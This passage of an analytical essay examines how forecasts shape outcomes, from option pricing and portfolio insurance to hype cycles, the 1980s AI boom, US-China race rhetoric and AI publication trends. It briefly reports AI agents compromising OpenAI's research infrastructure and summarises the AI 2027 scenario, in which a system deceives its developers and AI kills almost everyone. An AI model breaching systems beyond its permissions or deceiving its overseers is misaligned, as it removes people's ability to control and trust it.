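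Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a technique for keeping an investment fund's value above a set minimum. Portfolio insurers used the theory behind the formula to copy a put option rather than buy one, by selling shares or futures as the market fell and buying them back as it rose. This can work well for one fund, but if many funds do it at once, their selling pushes prices down, which makes each of them sell more. The theory assumes that a trader can buy and sell without affecting the price, which isn't true in a crash.

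If portfolio insurance deepened the 1987 crash, then an application of option theory helped cause an event that the theory treated as practically impossible. Writing in New Left Review, MacKenzie and the literary theorist Bamford call cases like this "counterperformativity". Markets seldom behave exactly as a model assumes, and the term covers only mismatches caused by people using the model. It is uncertain whether the 1987 crash qualifies, since MacKenzie concluded that it seems impossible to determine how large a part portfolio insurance played.

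Option prices have not gone back to matching the formula since the 1987 crash. Options on the same index with different strike prices now have different implied volatilities, a pattern called the volatility skew. Puts that pay out only after a steep fall cost more than the formula implies. This is partly because traders now know that steep falls happen, but MacKenzie cites work by Jackwerth showing that the skew is too large for this to be the whole explanation. MacKenzie suggests that the skew also protects the market as a whole, because higher prices for crash protection give market makers more of a cushion against losses. In 1987 the losses nearly bankrupted a chain of market makers, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the index futures traded, opened the next morning only after a bank guaranteed missing payments with three minutes to spare.

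However, Valognes (2026) describes the formula as still the benchmark for pricing European options (which holders can use only on the expiry date), although market prices persistently contradict its assumption that volatility is constant. Traders now use the formula mainly as a shared way to quote and compare implied volatilities, which would all be equal if the formula were right.

### The critics' case

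After 1987, option prices moved away from the formula and stayed away. MacKenzie argues that this would not have happened if the formula were simply the correct way to price options and traders had taken a few years to learn it. This answers the claim that the formula is correct for all time, but a sceptic could still say that traders learned in the 1970s that it was a good approximation and in 1987 that it ignored crashes. In that case, traders discovered facts about the market both times, and the formula did not change how it worked.

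Other changes in the 1970s could also have brought prices closer to the model. Trading costs fell, which made the model's ideal market more realistic, and MacKenzie accepts that new technology and free-market reforms contributed to this. Mixon attributes most of the change to the exchange. The gap for McDonald's closed as soon as the exchange opened, and he saw little sign of a break at any other date, including when a Wall Street Journal advertisement offered a calculator for the formula. The gap narrowed somewhat after regulators relaxed borrowing rules for market makers, but that may have been a coincidence, because McDonald's share price steadied at about the same time.

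Mixon also found that traders in the 1870s priced options much as traders do now. He tested seven regularities, such as implied volatility exceeding actual volatility and rising when share prices fall, and found all of them in both periods. Traders were using a rough version of the theory's hedging method seventy years before the theory was published. In 1902 the Wall Street Journal reported that London dealers who sold a call immediately bought half the shares it covered, as in the worked example above.

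Mixon nevertheless concluded that Barnesian performativity had occurred, because prices moved sharply towards the model once the exchange opened. His evidence doesn't settle this. The formula and the exchange appeared in the same year, so timing alone can't separate their effects, and his detailed before-and-after comparison covers only one stock. His result also seems to conflict with Galai's finding that early Chicago prices fitted the model worse than New York's. The two may have measured different things, since the general level of prices can fall towards the model while prices of particular options remain inconsistent with one another. If so, the exchange would explain much of the fall in the level, and spreading with price sheets would explain why prices of options on the same share later became consistent.

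Mixon found that options in the 1870s already had a volatility skew, which supports MacKenzie's argument more than it first appears to. If traders normally produce skews, then the years when Chicago prices came closest to the model were the exception, and those were also the years when traders relied most directly on the formula. The comparison is loose, because the 1870s data cover options on single stocks and the post-1987 skew is best known from index options.

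Brisset (2017) makes a more basic objection in *On Performativity*, arguing that the model never became self-fulfilling and that the 1987 crash proves the financial world never fitted its underlying theory. On this view, a decade of option prices matching the formula's output is not enough to make the model self-fulfilling, because the theory also describes how share prices move, and share prices continued to move differently.

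MacKenzie concedes much of this. He notes that the assumptions about trading costs and borrowing became more realistic but that the one about the random walk did not. The remaining dispute is over how much of a theory has to come true before it counts as having made itself true. Traders using the formula could change option prices because they set them, but they had no comparable way to stop share prices from jumping. *Empirical Investigation of the Black-Scholes Model* (McKenzie, Gerace and Subedar, 2007) reports Jackwerth and Rubinstein's finding that the distribution of the Standard and Poor's index looked lognormal before 1987 and has had fatter tails since, especially on the downside. Jackwerth and Rubinstein recovered such distributions from option prices, which suggests that before the crash traders priced options as if the random-walk assumption held. So Brisset is probably right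 about share prices, and MacKenzie has a good case that the formula shaped option prices for about a decade. The formula's effect was probably smaller than the contrast between 1973 and 1976 suggests, because the exchange and falling costs pushed prices in the same direction.

### What could play the part of arbitrage for AI

Arbitrage spread the formula's prices through the Chicago market, because traders with price sheets could profit from the mistakes of those who ignored the formula. It also limited which formulas could spread. MacKenzie imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula giving half or double the right value. Even if everyone had adopted it, people trading at its prices would have steadily lost money to others who spotted the error, and it would soon have fallen out of use.

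Arbitrage rewarded traders for getting the price right, and nothing rewards people as well for judging a claim about AI correctly. If a lab head says that AI will write most new software within two years, a sceptic can bet against AI companies' shares, but no portfolio pays out exactly when the claim is wrong. The bet is therefore risky, and the sceptic may run out of money before the two years are up. Competition between labs comes closer. A lab that dismisses a claim which turns out to be true may lose customers and staff to rivals that believed it, so labs have reason to act on claims early. But competition often rewards labs for doing what the others do, so labs that fear falling behind will also chase a false claim if their rivals are chasing it.

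How quickly errors are weeded out depends on how soon people can test a claim. If a company says that its newest model can do a task, and the public can use the model, outsiders can try the task within hours, and the company loses some credibility if the claim is false. A five-year forecast may attract money for most of the five years before anyone can show that it was wrong, as Musk's promises about self-driving cars did. A wrong AI forecast can therefore influence investment for much longer than a wrong option formula could have influenced prices.

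Even without arbitrage, a claim about what people do can make itself truer. For example, the capital asset pricing model, an earlier theory of share prices, implied that all investors hold the same mix of risky assets, which was plainly false. But the theory's supporters also promoted index funds, which hold every share in an index, and as these became popular, more investors did hold the same mix. MacKenzie says that this made the prediction "less untrue". Claims that most companies will soon use AI, or that a certain lab is the leader, can become truer in the same way, because adoption and reputation depend largely on what people decide. Belief in a claim does not determine whether a training method works, or whether share prices jump.

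Capability claims easily reach MacKenzie's generic grade, since investors and officials routinely use them. Many probably reach the effective grade too. OpenAI's promise of earlier releases after DeepSeek's announcement looks like an example, although nobody knows what OpenAI would otherwise have done. As with the price sheets, the people involved need not believe the claim. Once managers write a forecast into a budget or a chip order, employees who doubt it will still carry out the plan.

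The Barnesian grade is plausible for claims about adoption, and for claims about when an ability will arrive, because the money they attract may bring the date forward. The evidence will be weaker than in Chicago, where economists could compare thousands of trades with the model's prices before and after traders adopted it, because an AI milestone arrives only once. A claim about what a finished model can do now can hardly reach this grade, because believing the claim doesn't change the model.

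The most familiar counterperformative AI claim is a warning that prompts precautions, but portfolio insurance suggests another kind. Suppose a company runs a trial in which engineers review everything its coding system writes, and finds that the system rarely causes serious faults. Managers elsewhere believe the result and dismiss their reviewers to save money. Faults that the reviewers would have caught now reach customers, so the system becomes less reliable in use because people trusted the claim.

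## Hype cycles, promises and earlier AI funding booms

Option traders could compare the formula with market prices every day, but investors in a new technology often wait years to find out what it can do. In the meantime, they act on what they and others expect of it. The best-known picture of how these expectations change is the "hype cycle". Jackie Fenn introduced it in 1995 as an analyst at Gartner, an American firm that advises companies on buying technology.

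Gartner's hype cycle is a curve that plots expectations of a technology over time. It begins with a technology trigger, when a breakthrough or demonstration draws attention. Publicity then leads to a peak of inflated expectations. When products disappoint, interest drops into a trough of disillusionment. Companies that persist learn what the technology is good for on the slope of enlightenment, and ordinary buyers adopt it on the plateau of productivity. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, offered the curve to clients as a way to separate hype from reality and to decide when to adopt a technology. Gartner still tells customers that its method shows how a technology "will evolve over time", which is a prediction that researchers can test.

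### Tests of the curve

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own records for technologies that had gone through a peak, a disappointment and a recovery, and found that the records did not consistently fit the model. They proposed keeping the idea that expectations can overshoot and adding it to older models of how technologies mature.

The investor Michael Mullany ran a simpler test in 2016, tracking each technology through Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 onwards. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved along the curve roughly in order. More than 50 appeared on only one year's chart.

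Both tests compare Gartner's placements with Gartner's own model. Its analysts use their judgement to place and drop technologies, so a technology may leave the chart because an analyst lost interest in it or renamed it. The choice of measure also matters. Cloud computing is one of Mullany's few successes, yet its actual use grew steadily, with no bust.

Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared public expectations for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the shape of the hype varied a great deal. Citing their work, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) writes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that technologies with broad or vague uses recover more easily from disappointment, because supporters can propose a new use when an old one fails. AI fits this description. Since the 1950s the name has covered logic programs, hand-written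 rules and neural networks, and enthusiasm has risen and fallen several times.

The technology critic David Gerard goes further and denies that the curve has any scientific basis. He traces it to a magazine article by a writer named Fosdick, who admitted he had not quantified his observation. Gerard adds that promoters of failed technologies like the curve because it implies that those technologies will recover. Lee Rainie, who directed technology research at the Pew Research Center, conceded that the curve is "not specifically based on data" but thought Gartner's judgements often matched those of other well-placed observers. His defence supports Gartner's analysts more than the curve itself. Expectations often overshoot and then fall, but the tests give a company in the trough little reason to expect a recovery.

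A Gartner chart may also affect the technologies on it. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) studies firms that sell technology forecasts and finds that they do influence buyers and developers, but very unevenly. Managers who read that a technology is heading into the trough might postpone buying it, which would deepen the trough.

### Generative AI after its peak

In November 2024 Gartner estimated that hype for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) had just passed its peak. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reported this estimate in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which also surveyed researchers about hype. About a year later, Senator (2026) used the same hype curve in *Implications for AI Research* and judged that generative AI was still approaching its peak.

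Later events don't settle which of them was right. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that hopes of artificial general intelligence by 2027 were fading. That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described plans for computing capacity that would cost about $1.4 trillion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Use of the technology kept growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own) worked fewer hours in total than its research staff until June 2026, but 3.1 days for every day of human labour by mid-August. AI shares fell sharply that autumn.

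The curve has no fixed timetable, so almost any later slump could be taken as confirmation, including the fall in shares two years after the peak. A manager deciding in November 2024 whether to buy would have learned little from it. Capability, use and share prices also moved in different directions, which a single line can't show.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations, which took shape around 2000, studies the effects that expectations about technology have while people still hold them. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful but investors have to keep funding it. A 2006 article by Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, quoted in Nerlich (2017), called expectations "performative" because they attract the interest of people a project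 needs.

In the 1990s, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how promises win support for research, based on his studies of a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the international race to develop high-definition television. Researchers first promise something attractive but vague. A manager or ministry accepts the promise by providing money and time, and protects the project for a while from demands for immediate results.

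Once a sponsor accepts the promise, it becomes a requirement. The researchers have to deliver, and the sponsor, who argued for the project, has to show that it was worth the money. To check progress, they turn the vague promise into specifications and milestones. Meeting a milestone earns the next round of funding, which comes with new and more precise promises.

Competitors may doubt the promise, but they can't safely ignore it, because if it comes true they will have fallen behind and their own funders will ask why they did nothing. So they start similar projects, and the promise determines their agenda too. This process continues even if everyone involved has private doubts, just as traders used price sheets without believing in the formula. It stops when sponsors lose patience or move to a rival promise.

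This account explains why a promise can reorganise a field without coming true. Its evidence is mainly detailed case studies, which can trace one promise through an organisation but can't show how often promises have this effect.

### OpenAI's dated targets

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said the company might "totally fail at this goal". According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he also called the two targets the "core thrust of our research program".

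The next steps resemble those van Lente described. In March 2026 OpenAI told Will Douglas Heaven that the automated researcher would be its "North Star" for several years. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes how the goal pulled together separate lines of work, including reasoning models and agents. Other labs had the same goal. The Information reported that many researchers believe the first lab to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, may become impossible to catch. That belief gives rivals a strong reason to follow OpenAI even if they doubt its dates.

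On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. It defined a research intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

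OpenAI's data show real progress, but they also show how much the definition depends on "under human direction". From January to July, its agents succeeded more often at tasks of nearly every length, among those whose outcome OpenAI could determine. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for running finished models. The claim is defensible because an intern who needs supervision could have a record like this, but someone who in 2025 had imagined an intern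 working alone for days would probably not accept it.

Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises set so far in the future that nobody can check them. OpenAI's promises are better because they have dates, but a date helps only if the company fixes the test in advance. Its 2028 promise leaves more room for interpretation than its 2026 promise did. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, which OpenAI could demonstrate with one modest question or with a year of original work.

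It is hard to tell how much the announcement contributed to the result. Companies were buying coding agents, and Anthropic was also working towards AI that improves AI, so OpenAI would very likely have built something similar without a public target. OpenAI may also have chosen the dates because its unreleased models made them seem achievable. The target more plausibly affected how OpenAI divided its staff and computing power, and what its rivals thought they had to match.

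OpenAI still slowed down for safety despite both targets. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it put tighter security rules on its Astra models, and the computing power used for their reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall and left the total amount of training almost unchanged.

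### Japan's Fifth Generation and the AI winter

The best-documented case of an AI promise that spread from one country to others began in October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan for "fifth generation" computers, meant to reason with stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in televisions and motorcycles, and some Americans feared that computers would be next.

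Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, led the campaign for an American response. He was known for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of if-then rules, written by "knowledge engineers" who interview the specialist. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024), Feigenbaum warned that only massive public investment in expert systems could keep America ahead. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He also co-founded three companies in the field, so he stood to gain from such funding.

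Governments responded quickly. In 1983 DARPA, the American military's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost $1 billion according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Britain began the Alvey programme the same year, with about £350 million from government and industry, and the European Community started a programme called ESPRIT. An American industrial consortium set up to counter Japan funded Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form computers could use. Cyc's leader expected it to take 2,000 person-years.

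Fear of Japan probably doesn't explain all of this funding. DARPA sold its programme to Congress on the promise of military uses and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case, and it might have found money for those even without that fear.

Private investors joined in, partly because one expert system clearly worked. XCON, which began with 480 rules, turned orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into lists of parts to assemble. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator cites estimates that companies invested around $1 billion in expert systems in 1985 alone. One founder recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to form every week.

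At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale asked his audience to imagine a worst case in which, five years later, the military's vehicles had failed, Japan had given up, the start-ups had gone bankrupt, and researchers were renaming their projects because nobody would fund AI. Some people, he said, called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought this outcome unlikely. His warning didn't prevent the slump, and his listeners had little reason to act on it. Haigh writes that anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could get a well-paid job at the time. A researcher who made modest claims would have lost money and staff to colleagues who made bolder ones.

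The collapse began in the late 1980s. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle. Customers found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones, and by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. Expert systems gave unreliable answers to questions at the edge of their rules and couldn't learn. Many also automated only a small part of a job, and Senator's example is medical diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's time. Meanwhile, cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook the specialised machines that start-ups had built to run AI programs. Japan's project ended in 1992. The New York Times reported that it had cost more than $400 million, had missed many of its goals, and was giving its software away.

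### Did hype cause the winter?

Haigh argues that the 1980s AI boom was a government-funded bubble, and that its bursting began a two-decade slump. He supports this by comparing expert systems with relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas, and start-ups close to universities sold them at about the same time. Relational databases became standard in companies, while the market for expert-system software collapsed.

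The comparison only partly supports the idea that hype caused the fall. It suggests that expert systems failed because they were expensive to maintain, which would have been true without the exaggeration. Hype better explains why the fall was so steep. Without Feigenbaum's campaign and the rush of start-ups, fewer companies would have bought expert systems, and fewer would have given up on AI when the systems disappointed them.

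Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises a different explanation from the AI researcher James Hendler, who named three causes. The American government had cut AI funding in the 1970s, and the cuts took five to ten years to have an effect because existing projects ran to their end. AI researchers then disowned expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to problems on which they had made less progress. Cheap hardware also disrupted how laboratories worked. The first cause fits poorly with the funding governments added after 1983. Haigh also denies that the 1970s were a winter at all, since the research community grew steadily through the decade, whereas Senator counts the mid-1970s to 1980 as the first AI winter.

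Hendler's point about successes that were no longer called AI is stronger. Rule-based processing survived as a feature of databases from Oracle and other companies, but nobody called it AI. Haigh measures the winter partly by how often books used the term "artificial intelligence", which by 2010 was less than a third of the peak rate. By this measure, renaming work looks like a decline in it, and McDermott had predicted that researchers would rename their projects. Haigh warns that the chart probably understates how well the field held up, and notes that AI funding in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

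Feigenbaum's warning that Japan would take over computing was mostly a false alarm, rather than a prophecy defeated by America's response. The Japanese project failed to meet its own goals, and so did much of Strategic Computing, the American programme. The claim that expert systems would become a large industry was self-fulfilling for a few years, because investors who believed it created the industry. It stopped being true once customers had used the products long enough to learn what they cost.

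DARPA's funding still advanced speech recognition, and its support for a vehicle laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University gave later developers of self-driving cars an important foundation.

Senator sees the present boom as similar but much larger, with corporate investment in AI above $252 billion in 2024. He also points out that small firms made the specialised computers of the 1980s and sold them mainly to research laboratories, while today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world. These companies could keep spending through a disappointment that would have bankrupted a start-up in 1987, but if they stopped, the larger bubble could also do more damage.

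### The race with China

American officials and lab leaders now talk about China much as Feigenbaum talked about Japan. The AI Now Institute argues that predictions of imminent artificial general intelligence, together with talk of an arms race, make the industry's growth seem inevitable, since "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will". It notes that the Biden and Trump administrations both put government power behind American AI companies. It also argues that people who warn of extinction from AI strengthen this effect by presenting AI as too powerful to let a rival have.

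*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors, describes a fictional American company that automates its own research during 2027. China steals one of the company's models. When staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, the company has to choose between slowing down and keeping its lead of a few months. In one ending it continues for fear of China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone, while in the other it slows down and humanity survives.

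*AI 2027* presents the race between the US and China as part of the danger, but a reader may conclude that America has to win it. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks that talk of an AI race can start one, an argument he and Stephen Cave set out in 2018. Each side's reaction confirms the other's fears, as in Merton's example of two nations preparing for war. Racing also leaves less time for safety and makes governments less willing to share research. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and that its policy focused on applying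 AI throughout the economy.

There is also good evidence that the rivalry would exist whatever anyone said about it. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, years before most American politicians had heard of artificial general intelligence. AI's military and commercial uses are obvious enough that governments would notice them without hearing speeches about them. Today's warnings also have better support than Feigenbaum's did. He pointed to a Japanese plan, while Amodei, in arguing for export controls, could point to a Chinese system from DeepSeek that performed close to the best American ones.

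The two sides partly disagree about what the race is for. Competition over chips, models and markets would continue even if everyone stopped calling it a race. A race to superintelligence, in which the first to arrive wins everything, depends much more on belief, because nobody knows whether such a finish line exists. Vance's answer suggests that belief in it already makes American officials less willing to consider a pause. It is harder to find out whether American talk has changed China's plans, because the United States has also restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and Chinese leaders could be responding to that instead.

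## What AI researchers publish and what they say drives them

If promises can reorganise a field, as van Lente found in his case studies, they should change what its researchers publish. AI researchers publish their newest work mainly at conferences, and each paper shows what a few people chose to work on for several months.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied the topics of 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. ACL is the main conference on natural language processing, CVPR covers computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general. Software picked out the key phrases that best matched each paper's title and any keywords its authors had supplied. Khanbayov and Kurban matched these phrases to a fixed list of topic labels and counted the papers under each label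 by year and conference.

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were the topic of 5 ACL papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025. This ninetyfold rise overstates the change in what people studied, because ACL itself grew from 1,651 papers to 4,547 and some of the rise is a change of name. Use of "pre-trained language models", an older label for much the same systems, peaked at ACL in 2021 before the newer label replaced it. The number of papers with "language model" anywhere in their key phrases, which renaming affects less, grew about elevenfold, and their share of all papers grew about fivefold.

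| Topic | Earlier count (share of papers) | 2025 count (share of papers) |
|---|---|---|
| "Large language models", ACL only | 5 in 2022 (0.3%) | 447 (9.8%) |
| Any phrase with "language model", all five conferences | under 340 in 2022 (under 4%) | 3,720 (18.8%) |
| Diffusion models (used to generate images), all five | 128 in 2022 (1.5%) | 2,101 (10.6%) |
| Reinforcement learning, all five | 138 in 2017 (5.6%) | 1,202 (6.1%) |

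The number of reinforcement learning papers grew almost ninefold in eight years, but their share hardly changed because the conferences grew nearly as fast. Language models and diffusion models took a larger share of the field within three years. Older subjects lost share, including neural machine translation, which peaked at 64 ACL papers in 2019 and has stayed flat since 2022 while the conference nearly tripled in size.

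ACL's counts also depend on who submits there. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) suggests that NLP researchers might publish elsewhere because they have taken up topics, such as AI alignment, that fit better at general machine-learning conferences, or because they send the same work to different places. In the second case, the mix of topics at ACL could change without any researcher changing topic. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) sorted NLP papers from two periods into 70 topics and found that 39 of them, containing 62% of the papers, were split fairly evenly between the periods. This suggests that many researchers may have kept their subject and changed their tools.

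### How alike the papers have become

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked beyond AI, at the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They recorded how often each paper used each of a very large set of scientific terms. For each year, they measured topic diversity as the average distance between random pairs of papers, where 0 means the two papers used the same terms equally often and 1 means they had no terms in common. Two random papers overlap very little, so the average is always close to 1 and even important changes look small.

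Topic diversity stayed nearly flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell almost linearly from 2015, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to the field converging on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and later generative AI. Diversity fell by about 0.0019 a year until 2022 and 0.0011 a year afterwards, so papers kept becoming more alike, but more slowly.

Health and life sciences papers at first seemed to converge too, and faster after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of this to standard passages on licensing, data and authors' roles, and the apparent convergence mostly disappeared once they removed 105 stock phrases. Computer science papers have also become more uniform in layout. The share with a "Related Work" section rose from 32% to 66%. Format may therefore explain some of the convergence in computer science, but it is unlikely to explain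 most of it because deep learning has spread through the discipline.

### Why the counts can't identify a cause

Researchers may have turned to language models because of what companies claimed about them, because the models worked, or because they were convenient to study. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers could test the system, read extravagant claims about it, and meet students and funders who had read the same claims. A small university group could also study a powerful model by sending it questions over the internet, without paying to train one. Khanbayov and Kurban say that establishing causes is beyond the scope of their analysis, and any of the three reasons could explain the rise they found.

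Computer scientists' papers did not converge faster after 2022, which is weak evidence that the publicity after ChatGPT was not the main force drawing researchers toward the same topics. Earlier publicity could still have mattered, since by 2015 deep learning had both impressive results and enthusiastic promoters. The average distance between papers can also miss a large change, because it stays roughly the same when researchers move from one crowded topic to another.

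Publication dates make the timing even harder to establish. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) notes that an article published in 2023 may have been designed, written or even accepted before ChatGPT came out, and that ChatGPT became available to everybody at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The flat trends in mathematics and physics suggest that convergence was not general across science, but these fields can't serve as the missing comparison group because both the claims and the systems were about computer science.

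*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) tries to estimate the effect of deep learning on the number of papers in each field of computer science. It estimates a relative change of about 42% in computer vision. This is closer to a causal estimate, but it covers the effect of deep learning as a whole, including the technique, the excitement about it and the money that followed.

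To separate these influences, researchers would need something that changed money, computing power or publicity for some people but not for similar people. One example is a grant competition with a cut-off score. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are much alike, so if the winners later moved to different topics, the money would probably be the reason. A university that gained a large computing cluster a few years before its peers would offer a similar comparison. Either design would measure how much resources affect the choice of topic. Showing that a claim led to the resources would require separate evidence, such as a ministry's records of why it wrote the call for proposals.

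Another test would be to count papers on technologies that attracted bold claims and then disappointed. If researchers respond mainly to systems that work, the number of these papers should never have surged. In *Research as Resistance*, Sramek and Yatani (2025) say that their own field, human-computer interaction, has already had waves of papers on blockchain and crowdsourcing, but they give no counts. Even a surge might not show that researchers believed the claims, since some of the papers may have been written to check them.

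### A forecast of research topics that could fulfil itself

Khanbayov and Kurban also looked for signs that a topic is about to surge. They looked for topics that were new, growing fast, present at three or more of the five conferences, and still of modest size. Using rules fixed on data up to 2021, they flagged 71 topics as of 2022. Of these, 19 had tripled their 2022 paper count in at least one year by 2025. Among all 223 topics they monitored, 30 did, so a flagged topic was about twice as likely to surge as a typical one. Most flagged topics did not surge, which suggests that early popularity alone rarely makes a topic dominant. Tripling was also easier because the total number of papers more than doubled over the same years.

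They then applied the rules to 2025 and published a list of topics to watch in 2026–2028, including reasoning, AI agents and world models (internal simulations that an AI system uses to plan). They advise researchers to pick topics that meet the criteria. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, the test on past data was a private forecast, since nobody in 2022 could have acted on it, but the new list is public. If enough doctoral students take the advice, the list will make the method look more accurate than it is. One paper probably has little influence of this kind, but lab leaders and funding agencies have much more when they announce the next big topic.

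### Who pays for the work

Thais argues that private money dominates AI research to a degree unusual in science, and that many leading academics receive substantial support from technology companies. She puts private investment in AI at about $93.5 billion in 2022, but most of this went into businesses, so the figure is a poor guide to spending on research papers. She also borrows the idea of a "novelty trap", in which funding is plentiful but funders expect quick returns, so researchers gain by exaggerating how fast and how original their work is and by saying less about safety and reliability.

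Access to computing power has a similar effect. AAAI (2025), the field's main scientific society, notes in its report on the future of AI research that more researchers now work in companies, where the necessary hardware is easier to get. A company's public goals then become part of its researchers' jobs.

Sramek and Yatani think that academics are caught up in hype even without a company salary. Publications bring jobs and grants, so researchers gain by writing about a rising topic, much as early investors gain by backing a rising company. They point out that papers on generative AI multiplied while OpenAI's valuation rose quickly, but this adds little because two quantities can rise together for different reasons. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but researchers who expected the technology to matter would also have chosen to write about it.

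### Asking researchers directly

The AAAI panel for which Brooks wrote his chapter on hype also surveyed researchers, and 475 people replied. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, and 36%, or about 170 people, chose hype. Of these, 79% disagreed that current perceptions of AI's capabilities match reality.

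The next question was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" In response, 74% of respondents said that hype drives the directions of research, 12% said that theoretical research suffers, and 4% said that fewer students are interested in academic research.

The question is worded as if a mismatch exists and does harm. In total, 90% named a way the mismatch hinders research, although only 79% had said there was a mismatch. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in ten named a harm from a mismatch they had not agreed existed. None of the three answers in the summary lets a respondent say that research follows results, or that publicity has brought in useful money. The question was also about AI research in general. Someone might well think that hype drives colleagues' choices but not their own, and respondents were not asked how they had picked their last project.

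The 79% figure is also ambiguous. Brooks reads it as a judgement that people overrate AI, and most respondents probably meant that, but someone who thought the public underrated AI would also have disagreed with the statement.

Self-selection weakens the figures further. Brooks warns in his summary that people annoyed by hype had more reason to choose the theme. The 74% amounts to about 125 people, or 27% of everyone who took the survey. The views of the 64% who did not choose the theme are unknown.

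The summary also contains an arithmetic error. It reports that 59% of respondents favoured the community keeping a repository of predictions about AI and checking them regularly, but the 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed come to 69%. The other totals on the page add up, so this is probably a typo. Either way, most respondents liked the idea, though fewer than the 78% who wanted a project to fact-check claims about AI.

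The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers believe hype steers their field. It is much weaker evidence that hype actually does, because respondents know no more than anyone else about what their colleagues would have studied without the hype.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked respondents whether they agreed with some thirty controversial statements and what share of their colleagues they expected to agree. They analysed answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at NLP venues, about 5% of those who qualified.

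A survey asked NLP researchers whether scaling up existing techniques, with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, but on average respondents predicted that 47% of their colleagues would. This was the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement for any statement in the survey.

Part of the gap between predicted and actual agreement could come from the method. Respondents predicted agreement by choosing one of five bands, such as 0–20% or 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the middle of its band. People who have no idea tend to pick the middle band, so average predictions will be too high for unpopular views and too low for popular ones. Several other results fit this pattern. For instance, 74% agreed that private firms have too much influence over the field,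 and respondents underestimated that share by more than 15 points.

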